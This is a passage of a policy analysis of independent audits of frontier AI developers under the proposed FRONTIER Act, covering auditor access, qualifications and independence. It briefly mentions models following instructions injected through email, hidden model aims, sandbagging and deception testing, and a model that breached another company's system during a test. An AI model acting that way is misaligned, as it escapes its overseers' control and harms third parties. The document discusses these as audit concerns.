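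At AAL-3, the auditor would examine the full range of the company's relevant systems, procedures and risks. It would want its own evidence for things that a lower-level auditor accepts from company records, such as which model ran on which chips in a given month. Collecting that evidence in one visit would be difficult, so the auditor would probably need to be present, or have its own equipment in place, for much of the year.

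AAL-4 would allow the auditor to rule out deception serious enough to change its conclusions. For example, an AAL-4 audit should be able to rule out that Larch is hiding a whole training project in a rented data center abroad, with false invoices and a separate staff. The audit would have to be more or less continuous, since a company could otherwise wait for the auditors to leave.

Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for both technical and organizational reasons. In the Larch example, the auditor would need, among other things, to account for every large group of chips Larch could use, including rented ones, and to prove, without copying the weights, that the model on a server is the one it tested. It would also need better tools for finding hidden aims in a model. Larch would have to give outsiders lasting access to its most valuable secrets, and the auditor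 would need enough staff to do this work at several developers at once. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research on these problems, and want the leading developers to try out parts of the higher levels now.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no assurance levels. A compliance auditor must describe its methods and the kinds of information it reviewed, and an IVO must describe any limits on its work. An expert could roughly work out the level from the report, but a customer or a member of Congress probably couldn't. The under secretary could easily fix this by requiring every IVO to state a level next to its main conclusion.

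### Protecting weights and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors take away. Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, and an auditor who works for three competitors might unintentionally carry ideas between them.

An auditor can often use the weights without possessing them. Larch could keep the weights on its own machines and let the auditor send in a test program that returns only the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarize or analyze material too sensitive for anyone outside the company to see. But if Larch supplied that system, the auditor would again be relying on Larch, so someone independent should test it first with documents that contain known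 problems.

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would entitle both compliance auditors and IVOs to access to all the records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. But it treats the two quite differently when a developer wants to impose restrictions.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the developer may impose | Security protocols, including bans on notes and copies, and on-site review only | "Reasonable" protocols, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
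| Must the report describe limits on access? | Not expressly | Yes |
| Test for redacting the public version | The redaction serves a permitted purpose | It is also "reasonably necessary" for that purpose |
| Can officials challenge a redaction? | No special procedure | Yes; the under secretary reviews it within 30 days |

The restrictions on compliance auditors could be a serious problem. An auditor can't compare the network settings of 600 test runs from memory. If Larch let the auditor view the settings on a screen but banned notes, it could claim to have given full access while making the comparison impossible. The auditor could reply that notes were reasonably necessary, and a court might well agree, but by then the annual audit would be late. A better rule would let auditors take notes on a computer that never leaves the building.

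The July text also doesn't make clear whether "systems" includes a model's internal activity. An IVO has a strong case for access to that activity because it must judge whether safeguards are adequate. A compliance auditor has a weaker case if the developer's framework commits the developer only to testing the model's answers. Larch could reasonably argue that an auditor can check whether Larch ran those tests without looking inside the model.

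### What the public would see

The public would get only a summary and a redacted version of either report. The developer could redact trade secrets, security details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category might cover a great deal, since an adequacy report is largely about such mechanisms. If an IVO found that a filter against biological weapons failed in 3 of 50 attempts, the developer might black out the method, the number and the name of the filter, leaving the public with a sentence about "certain safeguards". The developer would have a good reason to hide the method, since others could copy it. But the failure rate would be much less useful to an attacker, and readers could see from it how serious the problem was.

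For an adequacy assessment, the "reasonably necessary" test gives officials a basis for objecting to excessive redactions. The under secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review, but a journalist or a customer couldn't. Before deciding, the under secretary could read the full report, which the IVO would already have sent. The Attorney General could get the full report and the supporting materials on request.

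The July text is inconsistent about who would see a full compliance report. A developer that redacts a publication must send the under secretary the unredacted copy. Yet under the passage on compliance audits, the under secretary and the Attorney General can see a redacted report on request. The under secretary would probably receive both versions, while the Attorney General might see only the redacted one. Congress could remove the doubt by giving both officials the full report, as it would for adequacy assessments.

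The bill would exempt the adequacy reports and supporting materials that the government holds from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets people request government records. Companies would be less afraid to give IVOs candid information, but outsiders couldn't use that law to check whether a cautiously worded summary left out alarming findings from the report. The exemption has no end date, so it would still apply after a model is no longer used, when its secrets may no longer need protection.

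### How quickly a finding goes out of date

Suppose Larch's auditor concludes in mid-December that the coding model follows its safety rules. On January 10, Larch connects the model to customers' email accounts. The audit was accurate, but nobody has tested whether the model follows the rules when a stranger's email contains instructions to break them.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important one changes. Larch's finding might apply only to a named version of the model, without access to email and with a particular filter switched on. Software could check those conditions every hour and notify the auditor when one changed. Things that change more slowly, such as who can stop a release, might need a thorough review only once a year, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

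The July text partly follows this approach for very large developers. If an IVO determines that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the under secretary. The developer then has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. The under secretary must receive the developer's response and the IVO's opinion within 21 days after the developer receives the supplemental report, which can be up to 28 days after the IVO's determination. The developer could easily change the model again in that time.

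The reporting deadline runs from the IVO's determination, not from the developer's change. The developer must give the IVO information on request, but Section 5 of the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to announce each change. An IVO that checks once a month could therefore discover a January 10 change in early February and report it a week later. Automatic alerts would remove most of that delay. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model.

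Compliance audits have no similar procedure. Larch's favorable report could stay on its website for a year after the model gained access to email, and a customer reading it in November would not know that the system had changed. Congress could require the developer to mark the report out of date within a few days of any change that breaks one of its conditions. The auditor would need to choose the conditions carefully, because a report that lapsed with every minor software update would soon be useless.

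## Who would be qualified to carry out the audits?

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The September accord behind the pledges also doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, as *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she would benefit from strict entry requirements, but she is right about the omission. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring either a team of model testers or an accounting firm, and the two would do very different work.

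### The skills one audit needs

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, claims that its newest model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An auditor would need at least four kinds of expertise to check that claim.

A model tester has to draw out the model's full capability by trying many approaches, connecting it to tools and noticing when it performs below its ability. But the tester probably can't judge the answers. Fluent laboratory instructions may contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment, and a routine-looking remark about storage may solve the problem that defeats most amateurs. Someone who has done similar laboratory work can recognize both. For nuclear weapons, the person judging the answers also needs a security clearance.

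A computer security specialist finds out whether a thief could copy the weights and run the model without its filters. Someone experienced in auditing organizations traces how Larch decided to release the model, chooses which records to sample, and notices when two managers describe the same meeting differently.

Few organizations have all four skills because, until recently, hardly any customers wanted them together. Virologists, hackers and auditors train for different careers and rarely share an employer. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, which can pay far more than a nonprofit or a government agency. Desai describes a similar split between technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, and assurance professionals, who understand internal controls and evidence. She argues that neither background automatically qualifies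 someone to assess a whole AI system.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the expertise use subcontractors or form consortia. This is probably the only workable answer for the next few years, but somebody still has to combine the findings. The biologist might report that Larch's model is dangerous only without its filter, and the security specialist that the weights are poorly protected but nobody has stolen them. Each finding may look tolerable on its own, but together they mean that a thief could take the model and run it without the filter. A lead auditor who understands only one of the reports could easily miss this.

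### The candidates

CAISI has the most experience among US government bodies, having completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its newest agreements cover assessments before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). It can also borrow security-cleared experts from other agencies. Its main weaknesses as an auditor are that its budget is small and that it has tested models, not companies.

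The president's June order may bring the government more technical staff. It told the federal personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). That doesn't help the government hire biologists or auditors. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, shows that a government can build a serious team.

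Among the nonprofits, METR has had the most inside access to the companies. It investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. It also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks before Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access" in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which is enough to investigate a few important questions very well but too few to examine a whole company of Anthropic's size.

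Nonprofits also have a political problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. An auditor's findings are less useful if many members of Congress dismiss them, even though these ties don't make the evaluators' tests any worse.

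Specialist firms such as Apollo Research know a great deal about a narrow subject. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Dobler, 2026, *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus*). Apollo looks for deceptive behavior, Transluce builds tools for understanding what models do, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the partners credible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

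All four have strong expertise in AI models, but none specializes in biological weapons or corporate controls. Anthropic has chosen a broader mix, working with METR as well as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and Accenture, a consultancy with more than 700,000 employees.

Anyone judging an auditor's qualifications should also inspect its test environment, because a firm that is good at designing attacks can still be careless about where it runs them. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's system during a test. According to a report in The Information, summarized in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the model had unintended internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing firm.

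Accounting and certification firms have large staffs and long practice in sampling records and reviewing each other's work, which the specialists lack. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work much as financial accounting firms do. Some of this work has begun. Schellman certified Anthropic's system for managing AI risks in January 2025. Desai also describes a joint service from the accountants' association AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

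Quarterly tests are more frequent than the FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit, but a service for businesses that buy AI agents isn't designed to judge whether an unreleased model could help start a pandemic. The main danger with accounting firms is that they will check the paperwork and miss problems with the safety work itself. An accountant can confirm that Larch's safety committee met, read the test results and signed the form, without realizing that the test was worthless.

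Academics have invented many of the methods that auditors use, and they can criticize a company without losing a client. In December 2025, for example, researchers at Stanford and other universities published a new edition of an index that grades AI companies on how much they disclose. But few university departments can store a frontier model's weights securely, students leave, and academic careers depend on publishing results that an audit would keep confidential. Academics are better suited to advising on methods than to running a large audit with a legal deadline.

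| Candidate | Model testing | Computer security | Weapons-related science | Auditing an organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with other agencies | Strong | Strong | Strong | Little experience |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Strong | Varies | Strong at a few, such as SecureBio | Growing |
| Specialist firms | Strong | Strong at a few | Usually weak | Usually weak |
| Accounting and certification firms | Usually weak | Good on company controls | Weak | Strong |
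| Academics | Strong in narrow areas | Strong in narrow areas | Strong | Usually weak |

### "Demonstrated competence" for compliance auditors

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would not require compliance auditors to hold a license. An auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, and would have to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches".

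An accounting firm could probably meet this requirement by hiring two consultants for a project. A firm founded last month by 20 former safety researchers might have more trouble, because it has no record of employing anyone and may know little about accepted auditing practice. The wording therefore favors established firms over people who know the models, although a new firm could solve this by working with an accountant.

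The developer would be the first to judge the auditor's competence, and no official would check it in advance. The developer might prefer an auditor who doesn't know which questions to ask. If the choice was clearly unreasonable, the government could sue the developer for breaking the audit requirement, but probably only after that year's audit had gone wrong. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage's organization, supports the bill but wants Congress to clarify some of its auditing provisions, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

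Light requirements make more sense here than for an adequacy assessment, which takes more judgment. A short list of required skills would still help. For example, the under secretary could require at least one person on the team to have run dangerous-capability tests, and another to have audited a company's internal controls.

### What an IVO would have to prove

Under the July text, an IVO's license application must include a plan that describes

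- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it would use;
- how it would recommend corrective action and check that the developer had taken it;
- how its methods would keep up with changes in frontier AI;
- any subcontractors; and
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of the subcontractors.

The under secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. An applicant with an excellent biology team but no security expertise should fail unless it has a suitable subcontractor.

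The requirement to keep up is sensible. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The requirement could also slow an IVO down. If a better test for sandbagging appears, an IVO whose approved plan names an older test might hesitate to switch. The same problem arises when its only nuclear specialist resigns. The bill leaves the procedure for changing a plan to the under secretary's rules, which should allow quick updates and routine replacements.

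An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment but would stay responsible for all of it. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. This would allow consortia in which, for example, an accounting firm holds the license, METR tests the models and SecureBio assesses biological risks. However, an IVO could end up doing little more than collecting and signing its subcontractors' reports. The under secretary could prevent this by requiring the license holder to employ someone able to challenge each subcontractor's work.

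Officials without a scientific background would have trouble judging such applications. The bill therefore has the under secretary set up procedures for panels of experts on specific catastrophic risks, who would advise on issuing and revoking licenses. A biology panel might notice, for instance, that an applicant plans to test only whether a model can answer textbook questions. The panels would have no vote. Their members would come from the same small pool of people whom the IVOs and developers want to hire, so a panelist who hopes to work for an applicant next year shouldn't judge its application.

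The standard for a license is also strangely high. The under secretary must find the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models an IVO assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. No assessor can ensure that, because the developer decides whether to follow its advice. A reasonable official would read the phrase loosely, but one who disliked the scheme could reject every applicant. If no applicant got a license, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

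The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs have licenses, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out of the market and how independent they are. Its first report is due a year after enactment, only six months after the licensing rules are due, so there may be very few licensed IVOs to describe. The reports also wouldn't have to cover compliance auditors, who would work for more companies under weaker rules.

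### Other ways to qualify auditors

Under Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, NIST would write voluntary guidelines for testing and verifying AI systems and study whether enough outside assessors exist. An advisory committee would recommend qualifications for those assessors. The bill wouldn't require developers to undergo audits, but it would fit well with the FRONTIER Act because the guidelines could clarify what "demonstrated competence" means.

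ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, already sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard for managing AI risks. It specifies, among other things, what auditors must know and how to work out the time an audit needs. An accreditation body can check certifiers against these requirements, which gives customers some protection against superficial audits. Certification applies to a company's management system, so it can show that the company has a process for reviewing risks but not that a particular model is safe.

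The EU's notified bodies are closer to IVOs because governments designate them and they need their own technical staff. A notified body under the AI Act may use subcontractors, but it must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate their work. Congress should copy that requirement, since it would rule out an IVO that signs reports without being able to evaluate them. The rest of the EU system is less useful as an example because notified bodies aren't responsible for judging the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models.

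Brundage and colleagues want the people who already evaluate AI to set up an accreditation program with several tiers and specialty endorsements. An audit firm might hold an endorsement for biological risks but not for information security, so a developer could see which partners it needed. An "auditor of auditors" would supervise the firms and could withdraw their accreditation. Like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, it would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval.

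Specialty endorsements are better than a single pass-or-fail decision, because hardly any organization would deserve a general license today. However, the paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could benefit from the market the paper describes. Existing evaluators would have to write much of the first standard, since nobody else knows the work as well, but they might define competence as whatever they already do. Government approval of the standards would partly guard against this if the government had experts who could spot the problem.

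### Private auditors or public examiners?

A large American bank hires an accounting firm to audit its financial statements, while government examiners look at whether it is taking dangerous risks. At the largest banks, some examiners work there all year. They can see confidential records and demand changes, and the bank can't replace them with a friendlier team. Fees from banks pay for much of this supervision, so it doesn't depend entirely on Congress funding it each year.

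A similar system for AI would let public examiners use classified information, compare several developers' secrets without working for any of them, and order a correction without first persuading an official in another office. Americans for Responsible Innovation favors starting with such a system.

But examiners can fail too. The accounting firm KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit opinion 14 days before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Federal and state supervisors had done better at finding the problems, and 31 of their findings were still unresolved when the bank failed. But the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough. Similarly, an AI examiner who discovers that Larch's weights are easy to steal is little use if the problem goes unfixed for a year.

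One argument for private auditors is that they can quickly offer model testers competitive salaries, while a federal agency may need months to hire them at lower salaries. Competing firms may also try different methods, which is valuable when nobody knows the best way to detect sandbagging. In the reactions that Trahan's office collected, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that third-party evaluation could quickly build capacity outside the executive branch. That capacity would matter if a president neglected the federal testers, although the president would still control the licensing of IVOs.

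The government needs its own experts even if private firms carry out most of the audits. An official who couldn't carry out an assessment would struggle to judge an IVO's plan or notice a bad report. The July text doesn't expressly provide for government staff to repeat an IVO's tests.

It would be better for IVOs to carry out the regular assessments, and for a small group of public examiners to handle classified subjects and repeat part of every assessment without warning. If 30 examiners cost $400,000 each per year, including equipment and office space, the group would cost $12 million a year. The government could afford that, but it is more than half of the annual budget that H.R. 9363 would authorize for CAISI.

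### Are there enough people for a report every six months?

The audits would not require very many people. Suppose five developers count as very large and each needs a permanent team of 25, with eight model testers, six security specialists, five experts in weapons-related science and six people who audit the organization. Those teams would total 125 people. If 15 developers also need an annual compliance audit, and each audit takes ten people three months, that adds the equivalent of about 38 full-time workers.

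Roughly 160 people is a large number for frontier AI evaluation, though a small one for the accounting industry. METR's team at Anthropic would make up less than a quarter of one adequacy team, and METR also works with OpenAI. The hardest people to find would probably be the 25 weapons experts, some of whom need clearances, and the 40 model testers, whom the developers also want to hire. Accounting firms could supply most of the organizational auditors fairly quickly.

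Later reports should take less work than the first. Once an IVO understands Larch's computing records and test environments, it can concentrate on what has changed, and software can check many of the records. But a developer can release several models in six months. If each one needs a new laboratory study with novices, the biology team could still be working on the first study when the next report is due.

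The July text would make the shortage worse by starting the duty for every very large developer at nearly the same time. Suppose the first IVO to get a license has room for one client. The one-year clock starts for all five developers, although four of them may have nobody to hire. If IVOs have room for only three clients in total a year later, two developers will be breaking the law and could face daily fines. The under secretary would then be under strong pressure to license weaker firms.

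Congress could avoid this by starting with two developers and adding the others as capacity grows. It could also let the first report focus on a few serious risks, such as biological weapons and theft of the weights, provided the IVO listed what it hadn't examined. For the first year or two, there are probably enough qualified people for consortia to carry out narrow assessments every six months, but probably not enough for five thorough examinations of entire companies on the same schedule, unless many safety researchers leave the developers to become auditors.

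## Can auditors stay independent of the companies that pay them?

The auditor that found 29 open internet connections at Larch would have to report them to Larch, which hired it. Larch couldn't lawfully refuse to pay because of the finding, but it could hire a different auditor the next year. The July text before the U.S. House would let a large developer choose its own compliance auditor and a very large developer choose its own licensed IVO.

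If an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from Larch and expects to keep the work for ten years, it could lose $10 million by displeasing Larch. Even without a bribe, the auditor might decide that 29 bad runs out of 600 still count as having "substantially complied".

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has made heavily polluting plants hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

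Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. By lottery, 233 plants moved to a new system and 240 stayed in the old one. Under the new system,

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
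- a central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings (the "back-checks"); and
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal in the old system, compared with about 5 percent in the new one.

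Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, so the reform reduced pollution at the worst plants without bringing many more of them within the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the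 difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The plants got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whom the plant can replace gains from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks, and an auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks can take the extra money without doing better work.

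### What carries over to AI

Larch's auditor faces the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat, and some of its work is just as easy to check. A government examiner could rerun a hacking test or compare the network settings for 50 test runs with the auditor's account of them.

Such checks need good records. An engineer can measure a chimney again next week, but Larch may have changed its model by then. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act lacks both records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. The July text would make very large developers keep the materials behind an adequacy assessment for at least five years, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to save a copy of the model as tested.

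Random back-checks are also much better at catching an auditor who falsifies many results than one who falsifies a single result. If an auditor falsifies 10 results and examiners repeat 20 percent of all results at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 percent. If the auditor falsifies only one, the chance is 80 percent. A factory auditor who hides one bad reading does limited harm, but an AI auditor might hide the one test in which the model explained how to make a virus spread faster. Examiners should therefore repeat all of the most important tests and a random sample of the rest.

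The hardest part of an adequacy assessment is estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and that estimate can't be checked with a second reading, as a measurement can. A regulator can't pay auditors a bonus for accuracy if nobody will ever know the right answer.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and the colleges that back-checked the audits never audited the plants in the study themselves. With only two or three IVOs, choosing one at random means much less. An IVO that checks a rival's work might also be harsh to win the rival's client, or lenient because the rival will check its work next year, but government testers at CAISI would have neither motive.

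### Financial auditing since Enron

American accountants have had this problem for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. But companies still pay their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favor of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't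 adopt the idea.

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms, the rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures since then:

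| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| All four | 26% | 20% | 8% |

These rates don't describe the average audit, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. Nor does a deficient audit mean the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. That is somewhat reassuring, but an auditor who gathered too little evidence may have missed an error that nobody has found.

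The latest improvement in Big Four inspection results may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that EY improved by chance at 1 in 6,000. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but the post suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient. Under President Trump, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can privately challenge draft findings, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, although the previous year's all had the same date. The post describes this explanation as partly speculation. Low rates also aren't new, since the rate was 12 percent in 2020.

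Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the drafts and challenges secret. An overseer of AI auditors could face the same doubts. Congress could reduce them by requiring the overseer to publish how many draft findings it dropped after an audit firm objected.

### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether new aircraft are safe to fly, has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 people on its payroll could approve parts of its work on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

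The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software did so repeatedly after a faulty sensor reading, and 346 people died in the crashes. In 2020, a House Transportation Committee investigation described a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who answered, 39 percent had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

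Delegation was only one cause. The House investigators also found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, and outside inspectors can't judge information they aren't given. Later in 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and allowed fines for supervisors who interfere with them.

An IVO's staff would be in a better position than Boeing's employees, since the developer couldn't fire them or decide their promotions. But the developer could still replace the whole IVO. The July text protects the IVO's report from last-minute pressure, because the government gets it as soon as the developer does. A compliance auditor doesn't have this protection, because it reports to the developer first.

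### The FRONTIER Act's rules on money

The July text is oddly stricter about money in compliance audits than in adequacy assessments, which need more judgment.

| Safeguard | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests between auditor and developer | Yes | Left to regulations |
| Ban on payment that depends on the result | Yes | Left to regulations |
| Disclosure | The audit report lists conflicts of interest | The IVO reports its funding and revenue |
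| License to lose | No | Yes |
| Immunity from lawsuits | No | Yes, with one narrow exception |

The ban on financial interests would stop Larch from hiring a firm that owns its shares. It's less clear whether a consulting contract counts as a "financial interest". If it doesn't, Larch could pay a firm $1 million for the audit and $5 million for advice on computer security, and the firm would have the same reason to please its client as Andersen had. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with this by naming the services that auditors can't sell to the companies they audit, and Congress could do the same here.

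The ban on conditional payment is easier to apply. Larch couldn't promise a bonus for a clean report or withhold part of the fee after a bad one. But it could still reward a mild report with next year's contract. A rule requiring companies to give the government a reason for dismissing an auditor would make that harder.

The under secretary would have to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding. An IVO would report where its money comes from and check its staff and leaders for ties to the industry. Disclosure would help an official notice if an IVO got 80 percent of its revenue from one developer, but it wouldn't make the IVO less dependent on that developer.

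A limit on each client's share of an auditor's fees would be more direct, though hard to set. International ethics rules for accountants treat it as a warning sign when a firm gets 15 percent of its fees from one listed client. If only five developers need IVOs, even a specialist firm that worked equally for all five would get 20 percent of its fees from each. A large accounting firm could easily stay below 15 percent, so a strict limit would favor the firms that know least about AI models.

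### Loss of license and the incentive to over-warn

An IVO would lose its license if the under secretary found that a model it had verified wasn't achieving "acceptable" risk mitigation, even if no disaster had occurred. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the model failed because the developer didn't carry it out.

This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems that its client would prefer to ignore, but it also rewards excessive warnings. If a license is worth $40 million in future profits and an unreported flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the IVO that license, staying silent has an expected cost of $40,000. Describing the flaw and a possible fix might take a day and cost $5,000. An IVO that cared only about money would therefore include this warning and all similar ones.

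The developer might then receive 300 recommendations and have 14 days to respond. The three that could prevent a catastrophe might be on page 90. A long list of specific recommendations might protect the IVO, but vague warnings wouldn't, because the IVO must have recommended an adequate fix.

The exception also makes it safer for an IVO to demand more than the developer will ever agree to, since it can then blame the developer if the model falls short. If the developer does everything the IVO recommends and the model still falls short, the IVO loses its license. But the developer can choose another IVO, which encourages fewer and milder warnings. An IVO might respond to both pressures by putting its severe warnings in an appendix and writing a reassuring summary.

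The under secretary could limit over-warning by making IVOs rank their findings and estimate how likely each one is to matter. Examiners could check some of the findings and compare IVOs' accuracy over the years. That would be closer to Gujarat's bonus, which rewarded accurate readings rather than high ones. It would also be fairer to revoke a license for careless work than for a bad outcome, because even a careful IVO can be unlucky, and careless work may not lead to a bad outcome for years.

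The threat to revoke a license may not be very credible either. If only three IVOs have licenses, revoking one could leave a developer with nobody to assess it. An official might prefer to overlook a bad assessment, and the IVO would know that.

### Immunity from lawsuits

Suppose an IVO approves a model that later helps someone release a pathogen. Under the July text, the victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", not for carelessness, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and treatments. Broadly, the IVO must have intentionally done something wrong, known that it had no justification and disregarded an obvious and very serious danger. An IVO that followed the bill and the regulations couldn't be held liable.

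The exception doesn't cover property damage. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and the model then caused $3 billion in damage to a power grid without injuring anyone, the grid's owners couldn't recover anything from the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs to lie in their reports, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. The IVO could still lose its license, and lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

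Assessors have a serious argument for some protection from liability. A nonprofit with 100 employees couldn't pay for the damage caused by a pandemic, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. Without protection, the most capable assessors might stay out of the market. Fear of lawsuits would also add to the incentive to over-warn.

But full immunity goes too far. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, supports the bill because he wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". An IVO that can't be sued for even gross carelessness is accountable only to the official who licenses it. A better rule would cap an IVO's liability for careless work, but not for lying, at perhaps ten times its annual fee. If the fee were $10 million, the IVO would need $100 million in insurance, and the insurer would have a reason to ask how the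 IVO tests models.

### Assignment by the government

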